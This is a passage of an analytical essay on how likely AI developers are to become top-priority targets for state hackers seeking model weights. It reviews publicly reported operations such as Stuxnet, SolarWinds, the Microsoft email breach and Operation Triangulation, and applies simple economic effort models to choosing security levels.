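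ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, a directive from January 2021, contains the current rules. The president and the national security adviser choose the top tier of priorities. Cabinet departments and agencies contribute to the rest, and a senior expert on each topic recommends priorities to the director of national intelligence. Only the director can change a priority, whether on instructions from the White House, after a routine review, or at any time to deal with an emerging issue. A company whose work suddenly becomes important could therefore move up without waiting for an annual cycle.

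The directive requires only that priorities "inform" how agencies allocate resources and plan budgets, so a high rank doesn't guarantee a large commitment. The officials who set priorities must also weigh the value of intelligence activities against the risk that the priorities become known.

In 2013, the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported on a leaked American list from April of that year. According to DW's *Germany* (2013), the list ranked targets from 1 (highest interest) to 5. China, Russia, Iran, Pakistan, North Korea and Afghanistan were at the top, and Germany was in the middle. Germany's rank depended on the subject. Its foreign policy and economic stability got a 3, new technologies a 4, and counter-espionage a 5. A German technology laboratory would presumably have started at 4, unless someone ranked it separately.

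Giving one subject higher priority can take resources from another. Intelligence Online's *Intel chief Tulsi Gabbard seeks fresh momentum from World Cup* (May 2026) reported that Washington's turn towards counternarcotics and Latin America had come largely at the expense of counterterrorism.

The count of 231 American operations in 2011, which comes from the same leaked budget as GENIE, may not include spying. The October 2012 directive defined offensive operations as those meant to manipulate, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy information, computers or networks. American doctrine treats spying separately, as "exploitation". If the 2011 count followed the same definition, it would have excluded the theft of a model's weights. The number of machines with GENIE implants, about 300 times larger, is a better indication of how much spying went on, although many of those machines may have belonged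 to the same few operations.

Nearly three-quarters of the 231 operations, or about 170, were against top-priority targets. Former officials told Gellman and Nakashima that these included countries such as Iran and Russia, and activities such as nuclear proliferation. These targets are so broad that an operation that slowed down one Iranian official's computer could have counted, and RAND would still class that operation as routine or lower if it took a small team a few months. Being in a sector or country that a state ranks first is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer will face one of the handful of top-priority operations in OC5.

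### Does a large workforce remove the need to ration?

This assumes that the state has too few resources to cover all its targets, which might not be true of a large enough state. At 100 people each, China's reported 175,000 hackers could staff 1,750 routine operations at once. The figure is rough and most of those people are presumably not elite specialists, but a tenth of them could still staff 175. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so assigning 100 people to each would take only a small share of China's hackers.

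A shortage of staff is therefore a poor reason for an AI developer to expect restraint from the largest states. More staff would have let the NSA use more of its idle implants, and they can also build tools, look for flaws and read stolen data. A state can hire companies to do some of this work. The Chinese contractor i-Soon, whose internal files leaked in February 2024, hacked foreign targets, including government ministries and telecommunications companies, for Chinese state agencies.

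Hiring more people does much less to solve the problem of exposure. In the earlier example, the state could use a flaw 50 times on average before losing it. If it attacks five targets a year, the flaw lasts about ten years, but if a larger staff attacks 500 a year, it lasts about five weeks. The extra people help only if they also find new flaws a hundred times as fast. Ablon and Bogart found that turning a known flaw into a working tool takes a median of 22 days, and they attributed most of the price of such tools to their value and short supply rather than to labour. Hiring more engineers to write attack code may therefore do little to increase the stock of flaws.

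A state also has difficulty recruiting more agents, because a laboratory has a limited number of employees with access to its weights, and some of them will never cooperate. More recruiters can approach more employees, but each failed approach may lead someone to warn the company. A state cannot quickly hire people whose expertise is years ahead of what is public, either.

A large workforce can even increase the harm from exposure. Every discovered operation affects the same government's foreign relations, so ten discovered in one year will probably do more damage than one. A larger workforce also means that more people know the secrets. Snowden worked for a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, when he took the documents that revealed GENIE, and i-Soon was also a contractor.

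None of this protects a developer from a government that is willing to be caught. If leaders expect little punishment, or want a model badly enough to accept it, they only have to weigh the tools, agents and access that the operation might lose. A state with a very large workforce could then attack every leading AI developer at once with good remote methods, but it would still have to choose where to risk its few agents and the zero-days it could not easily replace.

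## What do known state operations show about commitment?

If states ration their best methods, the operations investigators have uncovered should vary widely in cost, and the expensive ones should have had the most valuable targets. Four well-known cases allow a rough check: the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant, the compromise of the software company SolarWinds, the theft of Microsoft's corporate email, and Operation Triangulation, which spied on the iPhones of staff at the security company Kaspersky. Investigators attribute the SolarWinds and Microsoft operations to the same Russian intelligence service, so capability can't explain much of the difference between those two.

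### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, was malware that damaged uranium enrichment centrifuges at Iran's plant near Natanz. Most observers believe the United States and Israel made it, according to HITB's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*.

The target's value is unusually clear. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and former officials counted Iran and nuclear proliferation among the top-priority targets of American operations in 2011.

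The Stuxnet attackers used several zero-days and detailed knowledge of the equipment that controlled the centrifuges. They also had to reach a network with no connection to the internet, and RAND's scores place attacks on such networks among the six methods that gain most from extra resources. Stuxnet is weaker support for those scores than it looks, because the experts who gave them presumably had the case in mind. RAND lists the Iranian nuclear programme among its famous examples of severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security.

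Someone apparently had to carry the malware in. Proto Thema (2019) relayed a Yahoo News report that the courier was a mole whom Dutch intelligence had recruited at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. According to Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024), the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* named him in January 2024 as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai and was married to an Iranian woman.

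The newspaper's evidence is strongest for the existence of an agent. It spent two years on the story and interviewed dozens of people, including 19 employees of the two Dutch intelligence services, who told it that van Sabben had installed infected equipment at Natanz. But NL Times noted that *de Volkskrant* had earlier reported that the infiltrator was an Iranian engineer. Both versions come from the same newspaper, so they aren't independent, and the first got a basic fact about him wrong.

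His method is less certain. According to several retellings, he installed the malware on a water pump. iGuRu reported that Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, spoke to *de Volkskrant* but could not confirm the pump because the information was classified. It is also unclear how much van Sabben or his Dutch handlers knew, though *de Volkskrant* found that neither he nor the Dutch service knew the specifics of the operation. The article set off a debate in the Netherlands about whether the services had properly informed ministers and parliament. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* argued that the services were unlikely to have acted independently.

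The reported cost has the weakest support. Hayden reportedly told one of the newspaper's sources that Stuxnet had cost $1 billion to $2 billion to develop, so the figure is second-hand at best. It also changed as other outlets repeated it. NL Times reported that the software alone cost more than $1 billion, while Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Stuxnet Mystery... Dutch Engineer Disrupted Iranian Uranium Enrichment* said the whole secret operation cost $1 billion.

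If Hayden's reported figure is right, Stuxnet cost at least as much as RAND's budget ceiling for a top-priority operation, and perhaps twice as much. It would also have cost more than GENIE, the NSA's implant programme. That is some reason to doubt the figure, although developers could have spread the cost over several years. The money may also have paid for more than one operation. Cluley's *Stuxnet* mentions a belief that the United States later tried to use a version of the malware against North Korea's nuclear weapons programme.

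The exact cost of Stuxnet hardly affects its classification. The ceiling for a routine OC4 operation is $10 million, so Stuxnet would fit that category only if the lower estimate of its budget were a hundred times too high. Even without a cost figure, its combination of zero-days, specialised engineering and a human agent points to OC5.

The operation stayed hidden from about 2007 until 2010 and, by some estimates, delayed Iran's nuclear programme by several years. Its makers built the tool for one plant, but it spread around the world, reportedly to hundreds of thousands of devices, and anyone could then study it.

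If the Dutch reporting is right, the attackers drew on at least three countries' intelligence services. A defender who estimates the worst case from one state's abilities could therefore underestimate it, since an ally may have an agent that the state lacks.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a company in Texas, sold a program called Orion that organisations used to monitor and manage their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, hid a backdoor in it, and SolarWinds unknowingly sent the backdoor to its own customers as a software update. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives the sequence:

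1. The attackers got into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019. They first inserted harmless test code into Orion.
2. In February 2020 they began inserting the backdoor. Customers could download the infected updates from late March to early June.
3. On a customer's system, the backdoor did nothing for about two weeks. It then collected information about the system.
4. Some of the infected systems connected to the attackers' servers. The attackers looked at the information and decided whether to go further.
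5. A cybersecurity firm found evidence of the campaign in November 2020 and announced it in December.

The attackers apparently used the test code to see whether a change to Orion would reach customers unnoticed, though GAO doesn't explicitly call the code harmless. They took about 13 months to get from the break-in to the first working backdoor, and they had no access to any customer through Orion during that time.

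Most SolarWinds customers who received the backdoor saw no further activity from the attackers. CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)*, which four American agencies issued in January 2021, reported that about 18,000 customers were affected and that "a much smaller number", including fewer than ten federal agencies, had suffered further activity on their systems. The White House later counted nine agencies and about 100 private organisations, according to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*. SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had compromised fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor.

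The two later counts differ slightly, perhaps because a count of Orion victims would leave out organisations the attackers reached by other routes. On either count, the attackers pursued about 0.6 per cent of the organisations that had received the update. GAO described the chosen victims as customers of high intelligence value and the main purpose as espionage.

This is the best public evidence that priority affects commitment. One attacker had the same tool in the same product at thousands of organisations, so its capability was the same against each of them, but it put further work into only a few.

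Other factors explain part of the gap. Only some infected systems connected to the attackers' servers, so the attackers had fewer than 18,000 organisations to choose from. GAO doesn't say how many did. The attackers also had a reason to pass over targets they would have liked to spy on, because each further intrusion risked exposing the backdoor everywhere.

FireEye, a security company that the attackers had chosen to pursue, found the corrupted updates while investigating a breach of its own systems. By pursuing a company with unusually good investigators, the SVR risked losing its access to the other victims. The cut-off for pursuing a victim therefore reflects the risk of exposure as well as the victim's value.

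SolarWinds is hard to place on RAND's scale because the attackers paid for the preparation once and used it many times. Suppose the preparation cost $10 million (an invented figure) and supported 100 intrusions. Each victim's share would be $100,000, which is within OC3's budget, yet each victim faced a supply-chain attack that only a much larger budget could have produced. An organisation that is a low priority for a state can therefore still face the opening stage of an expensive operation. The other 17,900 or so customers had a Russian backdoor on their networks and avoided the later stages mainly because the SVR wasn't interested enough in them.

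### The Microsoft email breach

Three years later the same service broke into Microsoft by guessing a password. Microsoft (2024) announced on 19 January 2024 that it had detected the intrusion a week earlier. It named the attacker as Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments identify as part of the SVR.

The attack began in late November 2023 with password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. This worked on an old test account that Microsoft had never protected with a second login step. According to Microsoft's technical guidance (2024), the attackers then found an old test application with high privileges in Microsoft's corporate systems and used it to give applications they had created full access to the company's mailboxes.

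Midnight Blizzard's hackers read the email of Microsoft's senior leaders and of employees in its cybersecurity and legal teams, among others, and took some messages and attachments. At first they were looking for what Microsoft knew about their own group. That information is valuable to an intelligence service because it shows which of its operations and tools a major defender has already noticed.

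The attack required no flaw in any Microsoft product, so the group risked no zero-days. The group took care to try only a small number of accounts, make few attempts, and send its traffic through networks of household internet connections to disguise where it came from. Using the old application to reach the mailboxes also required a good knowledge of Microsoft's systems. One or a few skilled people could still plausibly have done all this in the six or seven weeks before Microsoft noticed, which would put the break-in at OC2 or OC3.

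The group was capable of much more. According to Microsoft's guidance, it has used supply-chain attacks and, "in some highly targeted cases", advanced methods of defeating an organisation's login systems. It presumably saw no need for them here. If Microsoft had set up the test account under its 2024 rules, the account would have had the second login step, and the attackers would have needed another way in. They might have tried a different account or company, or committed more resources. We can't tell which from this breach, because the low-effort method worked.

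The attackers' effort seems to have grown after they gained access. Microsoft (2024) reported in March that the group was using passwords and other secrets from the stolen email to try to gain more access. It had reached some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems, although in January Microsoft had found no evidence of access to source code. Some parts of the attack, such as password spraying, were up to ten times as large in February as in January. Microsoft described "a sustained, significant commitment of the threat actor's resources, coordination, and focus".

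Microsoft had an interest in stressing how determined the attacker was, because the group had just stolen its executives' email. Password spraying also takes little effort, so ten times as much of it may still take very little. The group's commitment could also have risen sharply without any change in how highly it ranked Microsoft. By February it had already been detected, so it had less to lose from noisy methods, and the stolen secrets made further attempts more likely to succeed.

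### Operation Triangulation

In June 2023 Kaspersky, based in Moscow, disclosed that someone had been spying on its employees' iPhones. It had noticed suspicious traffic from several phones while monitoring its office Wi-Fi. The attackers had targeted dozens of its staff, according to IT-Online's *Kaspersky warns that Coruna is part of Operation Triangulation cyberespionage* (2026), and the campaign had been active since 2019.

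The attackers sent malicious attachments through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and took control of the phone without the owner touching anything. Kaspersky identified four zero-days in the attack. Schneier (2024), in *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days*, explains that one of them involved a hardware feature that outside researchers had not known about. It let the attackers bypass protections that normally limit the damage even after an intruder has reached the core of the system. According to The Stack, the attack had 14 steps and used 11,000 lines of code.

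Kaspersky is probably valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it investigates state hacking. Its researchers' phones could show which operations it had found and what it planned to publish. The SVR looked for the same kind of information at Microsoft.

The tools alone don't prove that the attackers considered Kaspersky a high priority. Taking over an up-to-date iPhone without the owner clicking anything requires tools of this kind, whoever the owner is, so the difficulty partly reflects Apple's defences. The attackers may also have used the tools against other targets. Estimates of infected phones range from dozens to thousands, and the Russian government alleged that the campaign also spied on its diplomats.

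The attackers' willingness to risk losing their tools is better evidence of commitment. They used four zero-days against people whose job was to find such exploits, on phones that connected to a network those people monitored. Kaspersky found them, and Apple then fixed all four flaws and closed off the hardware feature. An attacker with little interest in the company would probably have used the tools elsewhere.

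#### Who was behind it

Russia blamed the United States, specifically the NSA. The Record's *Spyware attack chain used previously unknown iPhone hardware feature, report says* noted that Apple denied the Russian claims, and PC Gamer's *iOS exploit kit Coruna may have begun life* reported that the American government has neither confirmed nor denied them. Kaspersky has not named a state.

In March 2026, Google and the security company iVerify described Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws). Two of them used flaws that Triangulation had also used. This was weak evidence of a common author, because the details had been public for years and other people could have written their own exploits. Kaspersky's *Coruna* compared the code itself and found that one of the kit's exploits was an updated version of the one from Triangulation, and that four others shared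 its framework. Kaspersky said it was confident the same author had written both.

Two former employees of L3Harris, an American defence contractor, told TechCrunch that its hacking division, Trenchant, had at least partly developed Coruna. They spoke anonymously, but both had known about the company's iPhone tools (Schneier, 2026, *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*). iVerify also saw similarities between Coruna and earlier tools from groups linked to the American government.

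Together, these claims make it likely that an American contractor wrote some of the code in Triangulation, but they don't establish who used it. *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) describes the tools as intended for "Western spies", which could mean several governments. The evidence also depends on two anonymous witnesses and on Kaspersky, which is an expert on the attack but also a Russian company and the attack's victim.

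#### What exposure cost the attackers

The Coruna findings also show that the attackers lost less in 2023 than it seemed at the time, when Kaspersky appeared to have destroyed an extremely expensive tool. The attackers lost the use of four flaws and one hardware trick, but the developers kept the framework and continued to work on it. They wrote two of the four additional exploits after Kaspersky's disclosure, and they added support for Apple processors that came out later that year.

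They then lost the kit in a different way, as other groups began using it. Google first saw Coruna in 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it. A suspected Russian group later used it against people in Ukraine, and then a financially motivated group in China used it in attacks that could steal cryptocurrency. By then Apple had fixed the flaws, but the kit still worked on phones whose owners hadn't installed the updates.

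### The four operations compared

| | Stuxnet | SolarWinds | Microsoft email | Triangulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | United States and Israel, reportedly with Dutch help | Russia's SVR | Russia's SVR | Unconfirmed; Russia accuses the NSA |
| Value to the attacker | Delaying Iran's nuclear programme | Secrets of government agencies and selected companies | At first, what Microsoft knew about the group | Probably what Kaspersky knew about state hacking; perhaps diplomats' secrets |
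| Time | Years of preparation, then about three years in use | About 22 months from first break-in to discovery | Six or seven weeks to detection, then further attempts | About four years |
| Tools and people | Several zero-days, specialised engineering, a reported agent | A backdoor in a supplier's update, then individual attention to about 100 victims | A guessed password and an old test application | Four zero-days and an unknown hardware feature |
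| Result | Hundreds of machines damaged; the malware spread and became public | Nine federal agencies and about 100 companies compromised | Executives' email stolen, later some source code reached | Dozens of employees targeted; Apple fixed the flaws |
| Probable category | OC5 | OC4 or OC5 for the attack on the supplier | OC2 or OC3 for the break-in, possibly higher later | OC4 or OC5 |

The categories in the last row are estimates, because outsiders can date an operation and examine its code far more easily than they can count the people behind it. Triangulation, for example, is hard to categorize. Cole, of iVerify, said that Coruna took "millions of dollars to develop", which could fit within the $10 million budget of a routine operation, but knowledge of a secret hardware feature looks more like the expertise that OC5 requires.

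The SVR's two operations are the most useful pair to compare because both would have the same actor label. A company that planned for the Microsoft break-in would have needed a second login step on every account and a review of old applications. Neither measure would have kept the backdoor out of an Orion customer's network, because the customer installed it as part of a genuine update from a trusted supplier.

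### Inferring commitment from discovered operations

To prove from the table that states spend most on the targets they rank highest, an analyst would need to know the rankings from some source other than the spending. Otherwise the argument is circular, because she infers from an operation's cost that the target was a top priority, then cites the same operation as an example of how much states spend on top priorities.

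Stuxnet is the only case with good evidence, independent of the attack itself, that the target was a high priority. That evidence is the public alarm over Iran's nuclear programme and officials' descriptions of American targets. Most of the evidence that Kaspersky was a high priority is that someone used such good tools on it. The evidence from SolarWinds is less circular because investigators could see which organisations the attackers ignored, but GAO judged that the chosen victims had high intelligence value only after the attackers had chosen them.

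An attacker's tools and the duration of an operation can both mislead investigators. An investigator who saw only the guessed password at Microsoft would underestimate the attacker. One who found Coruna on a cryptocurrency owner's phone in 2025 might suspect a major intelligence service when the attacker was a thief with a second-hand kit. States also sometimes use zero-days against many targets. GAO describes a campaign in early 2021 in which hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security exploited zero-days in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, putting about 400,000 customers at risk. A zero-day on one of those servers is weak evidence of how much the ministry cared about the server's owner.

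An operation's duration is weak evidence of commitment for a similar reason. If malware stays on a phone for four years, a team might read its output every day, or someone might spend an hour a month on it. The SolarWinds attackers waited months for customers to install an update, and much of that time required no work from them.

The larger difficulty is that most well-resourced state attacks apparently never become public, as experts told RAND, and the most successful ones are the least likely to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state carries out 100 routine operations and five top-priority ones, and that 20 per cent of the routine operations and 10 per cent of the top-priority ones eventually become public. On average, the public would learn of 20 routine operations and 0.5 top-priority ones. A researcher counting known cases would conclude that routine operations were 40 times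 as common as top-priority ones, when they were 20 times as common.

The top-priority operations that become public are unusual. Stuxnet was sabotage, which leaves broken machines, and it spread to computers its makers had no interest in. A thief who copies a file can leave everything working. Stuxnet is therefore a good guide to how much states will spend on a target, but not to how likely a victim is to notice the theft of model weights.

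The victims that found the other three operations, FireEye, Microsoft and Kaspersky, are also unusual because they all detect intruders as a business. Even so, Kaspersky may have missed Triangulation for four years, and the SVR was inside other organisations for months before FireEye raised the alarm. Similar operations against companies with weaker monitoring could easily have ended unnoticed, and would then be missing from any count of known cases.

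A developer's clean record is limited evidence that it was not attacked, because it may have failed to notice an operation. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that it faced a top-priority operation last year, and that it would have noticed such an operation only 20 per cent of the time. A year without an alarm lowers the 10 per cent chance to about 8 per cent (0.08 ÷ 0.98). If its monitoring would have caught 80 per cent of such operations, a year without an alarm would lower the chance to about 2 per cent.

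## Should priority set the protection an AI developer needs?

Russia's SVR guessed a password to get into Microsoft, but it spent 13 months preparing the attack that reached SolarWinds' customers. An AI developer has to choose its protection before it knows which kind of operation it will face. One argument would base the choice on how highly capable states rank the developer:

1. The most capable states can break into almost any organisation if they commit enough resources.
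2. They can't commit that much to every organisation, so they ration their effort.
3. A defence has to stop the effort an attacker will actually make, which may be far less than the most it could make.
4. A model of great strategic value will draw a top-priority operation from at least one of these states.
5. The developer of such a model therefore needs more than protection against routine operations.

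Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, made much the same case. Jeffrey Ladish runs the non-profit Palisade Research and previously worked on security at the AI company Anthropic. He said that advanced states can compromise almost any target, but that the cost forces them to choose targets carefully. In his view, SL4 might be enough for a company that was "number 400 on their priority list", while a company that the top states really wanted to steal from would need SL5.

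The claims about reach and rationing are fairly safe, since even a state with a very large workforce has few agents or zero-days that it could easily replace. The claim that a valuable model will draw a top-priority operation is harder to support. One of Ladish's examples is the F-35 fighter. Chinese hackers stole its designs after the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property. They broke into some of the less secure companies working on the aircraft and used that access to reach others. The theft shows that a state will pursue a secret of great strategic value, but the contractors' weaker security may have made a top-priority operation unnecessary.

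*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes model weights as priority targets for state intelligence services. It cites a 2024 American threat assessment that identified AI as a priority target, and experts who reported that states were actively targeting American AI capabilities. Both are evidence about the industry, and weaker evidence about any one company. Three of the paper's 12 authors disclose that they also work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers.

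The handful of targets a state prioritises most could include an enemy's nuclear forces, war plans and leaders' communications, so an AI laboratory has strong competition for a place among them. A sufficiently powerful AI model seems likely to be one of these targets, but nobody outside the intelligence services can say how powerful it would have to be. It is therefore safer to estimate the probability that a laboratory is a top target than to assume that it is.

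### Why the existence of a capable attacker is not enough

If the existence of a capable state were enough reason to require SL5, every organisation would need it. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, examined this problem for ordinary internet users. In the traditional threat model, one attacker faces one defender and keeps trying until an attack works or he runs out of attacks, so the defender has to block every possible attack. Herley pointed out that this follows only if the attacker is "sufficiently motivated", and that most people never meet such an attacker. Even if there were two million attackers, two billion internet users would outnumber them 1,000 to one.

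The traditional model also makes it impossible to choose between defences, because it treats anything short of a complete defence as worthless, even a measure that blocks half of all attacks. Yet most people ignore most security advice and are not regularly harmed. Herley concluded that cost is the main limit on attackers' effort. In the abstract of a talk, Herley went further, arguing that attackers' economic constraints matter more than their technical capabilities for reducing harm to internet users.

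Herley was writing about criminals who need to make a profit, and he put attackers with other motives in a separate category. A state doesn't have to earn back what it spends on an operation. It still needs staff, tools and agents, which limits what it can do, but the other constraints Herley describes do little to protect an AI laboratory from a state.

One of those constraints is the difficulty of finding good victims. Herley calculated that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and a thief needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the thief must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs value to be visible and concentrated in a few places. A state looking for valuable AI models has both, because only a few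 companies train the most advanced models and they advertise the results.

Criminals also struggle to turn access into money. A bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer, for example, so a stolen password is often worth much less than the balance of the account. A state that steals model weights doesn't have this problem, because it can run the model itself. The economic reasoning that explains why most organisations don't need to fear a determined state therefore gives the leading laboratories good reason to fear one.

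Herley quotes a textbook rule that protection should be consistent with the value of what it protects. He considers the rule too vague, because it doesn't specify what a defender can safely neglect. A simple model can make it more precise.

### A model of how much effort a target attracts

The numbers in this illustrative model don't come from any real operation. A state decides how much effort, *e*, to put into stealing something it values at *V*. Each unit of effort costs the state *k*, and the developer's defence has strength *d*. The state's chance of success is *e*/(*e* + *d*), so it succeeds half the time if its effort equals the strength of the defence. Economists often use this ratio to describe contests in which both sides spend resources to win a prize.

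After costs, the state expects to gain:

*V* × *e*/(*e* + *d*) − *ke*

It should keep adding effort until one more unit costs exactly as much as it adds to the expected prize. This happens when:

*Vd*/(*e* + *d*)² = *k*

Solving for *e* gives the state's best effort:

*e* = √(*Vd*/*k*) − *d*

The result is above zero only if *V* is greater than *kd*. Otherwise the state does best to leave the target alone. If it does attack, its chance of success is:

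1 − √(*kd*/*V*)

With the cost of effort, *k*, set at 1, the model gives these results:

| Value to the state (*V*) | Defence (*d*) | Best effort (*e*) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 100 | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

If the prize's value rises from 4 to 100 and the defence stays the same, the state's chance of success rises from 50 to 90 per cent. The developer needs a defence of 25 to bring it back to 50 per cent. Because the chance of success depends only on *kd*/*V*, a developer has to strengthen its defence in proportion to the prize's value to keep its risk steady. This is a precise version of the textbook rule, except that the relevant value is the prize's value to the attacker, which may differ greatly from its value to the owner.

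The state makes the same effort, 9, against the very weak defence of 1 and the strong defence of 81. It stops at 9 against the weak defence because it is already very likely to succeed, and against the strong one because more effort isn't worthwhile. Between those two levels, a better defence can lead the state to make more effort. If the developer improves its defence from 1 to 25, the state's effort rises from 9 to 25, but its chance of success still falls by 40 percentage points. More attacks after a security improvement therefore don't necessarily mean that the improvement failed.

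Both *V* and *k* reflect the attacker's priorities. The cost of effort, *k*, includes the value of whatever else the state could have done with the same people and tools. If a war gives the state's hackers more urgent work, *k* rises and the laboratory becomes a less attractive target, even though its AI model is as valuable as before.

A state's capability limits its effort, *e*. Against a defence of 25 around a prize worth 100, the state wants to make an effort of 25. If it can manage only 5, its chance of success is 5/30, or about 17 per cent. A state that can manage 30 and a state that can manage 1,000 will both stop at 25 and have the same chance of success. Once a state can make as much effort as it wants to, extra capability makes no difference in this model, so the developer should set its defence by how much the state wants the prize.

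However, capability can also lower the cost of effort. If better tools halve a state's cost per unit of effort, its chance of success in the same case rises from 50 to about 65 per cent. Doubling the value of the prize would have the same effect. A developer therefore can't ignore improvements in a state's capability, even if its own rank stays the same.

### Attackers who can keep trying

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) reaches a similar result with a different model, adapted from a weapons-deployment model that originated at RAND around 1951. In the adapted model, an attacker makes a series of independent attempts. Each costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, and the attacker wins a prize *G* if at least one succeeds. If he makes *y* attempts, his chance of winning is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*y*.

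Ebel and Mitra showed that the attacker won't try if *s* is no higher than 1 − exp(−*c*/*G*). If the prize is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, this threshold is about 9.5 per cent, so a system that lets through 9.5 per cent of attempts would deter a rational attacker. If the prize is worth 100 times the cost, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. By their formulas, an attacker facing the same system would then be willing to make about 23 attempts, and would succeed 90 per cent of the time.

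A developer that sets its security budget by estimating its losses will tend to spend too little if it treats theft as a fixed hazard, like fire. In an influential model by Gordon and Loeb, the chance of a breach depends only on the system's initial vulnerability and the defender's spending. For a broad class of cases, the defender should never spend more than about 37 per cent of the expected loss. Ebel and Mitra later added an attacker who responds to the defences, and found that the best investment was generally substantially higher. It could also jump abruptly with a small change in the system's initial vulnerability.

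### What the effort model leaves out

In the effort model, all effort is interchangeable, but a strong defence against hacking does little to stop an employee the attacker has recruited. RAND warns that extra investment against one type of attack doesn't make up for gaps against another. For a state that can choose its method, *d* is therefore closer to the strength of the developer's weakest defence than to the average strength of its defences.

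The model also assumes that the state can adjust its effort smoothly and knows how strong the defence is. In practice, it can't recruit a fraction of an agent, and it may learn the strength of the defence only by attacking. What the state stands to lose from exposure also doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to its effort.

Instead of stealing the model, the state could train a similar one itself or wait for someone to publish one. *V* should therefore be the advantage of theft over the state's next best option. If a company releases a nearly equivalent model that anyone can download, *V* could fall sharply overnight. *V* might also be low for a state that is already building an equal model, and high for one that can't get enough chips to train its own.

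Governments can deter a state from stealing model weights without changing the developer's defences. Gekker and colleagues propose that the United States prepare responses to such theft, such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences, and make some of its position public. In the effort model, doubling *k* protects the developer as much as doubling *d*, so a credible threat could protect the developer as much as a lot of security equipment would. The threat would be less credible if the thief expected to avoid blame. Gekker and colleagues write that the American government usually identifies who is behind a major operation but finds it harder to produce convincing public proof. They also warn that calling AI systems strategic assets could advertise their value and vulnerability, which might raise *V*.

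The model supports the claim that protection should increase with a target's value to capable attackers, but none of its numbers corresponds to a security level, so it can't show whether a particular laboratory needs SL4 or SL5.

### Should a developer plan for what states can do instead?

Military planners often learn to prepare for what an enemy could do rather than what they think it wants to do. An enemy can change its intentions overnight or lie about them, while its opponents may need years to build the forces to stop it. Capabilities are also easier to observe than intentions. On this view, a developer that relies on currently being a low priority for attackers makes the same mistake as a general who leaves a border undefended because the neighbouring country seems friendly.

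A state can change its priorities faster than a laboratory can reach SL5. The American rules allow the director of national intelligence to change a priority at any time, and other governments can presumably do the same. RAND wrote that some of the work needed for SL5 may take years, and Ladish cited a suggestion in its interim report that the research and development alone might take as long as five. If a state made a laboratory a top priority in March 2027 and the laboratory took five years to reach SL5 in response, the state would have until March 2032 to steal the weights of the laboratory's current model and several newer ones.

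Underestimating its rank as a target can also harm a developer more than overestimating it. A developer that overestimates its rank wastes money and slows down its research, but one that underestimates it may permanently lose control of its weights, because nobody can force a state that has stolen them to delete every copy.

These are good reasons for a developer not to wait for proof that it has become a top priority. They don't show that capability should determine how much protection a developer needs, because then the pump manufacturer and the AI laboratory would again need the same amount. Military planners don't follow the rule that literally either. They can't fortify every town an enemy could reach, so they consider which ones it would want to attack. The Defense Science Board, for example, advised concentrating the strongest protection on nuclear forces and a few conventional ones.

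Critics of capability planning also argue that it drives arms races, because each side's preparations give the other more to prepare for. This concern matters less for AI developers, since a better-guarded data centre doesn't threaten other countries, although the threats of punishment that Gekker and colleagues propose might.

A developer can move up an attacker's list of targets faster than it can strengthen its defences, so it should set its protection by the highest rank it is likely to reach before it could finish strengthening them again. A second login step might take a month to introduce, so the developer's present rank is a reasonable guide. An isolated data centre takes five years, so the developer has to consider the models it might own by then. A laboratory that is fortieth on a state's list today, but plans to train a model in three years that would move it to second, may already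 be late in starting to build one.

Unlike a general, who cannot control an enemy's plans, an AI developer can influence how highly attackers prioritize it, because that depends largely on its own decisions. It also knows about its next model before most outsiders do, and it can delay training until better protection is ready, although competitors may not wait.

A leading laboratory could also become a higher-priority target for reasons outside its control, such as a war, a ban on chip exports or the failure of a state's own AI programme. The further ahead it has to plan, the fewer attacks it can rule out, so for the security measures that take longest to put in place, it will end up planning for nearly everything a capable state could do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend starting slow measures early to keep the option of stronger protection open, even if the timing is uncertain.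 The pump manufacturer can still rule out a top-priority operation with some confidence, because nothing it is likely to make in five years would justify one.

### How can a developer choose without knowing its rank?

No state publishes its list of targets, so a developer has to work with a probability. Suppose it has SL4 protection, which fails against 10 per cent of routine operations and 80 per cent of top-priority ones. Suppose SL5 would fail against 2 per cent and 30 per cent respectively. All four rates are invented. If the developer faces exactly one operation, which may be of either kind, its risk of theft is:

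| Chance that the operation is top-priority | Risk of theft with SL4 | Share of the SL4 risk from top-priority operations | Risk of theft with SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% | 30% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 17% | 47% | 4.8% |
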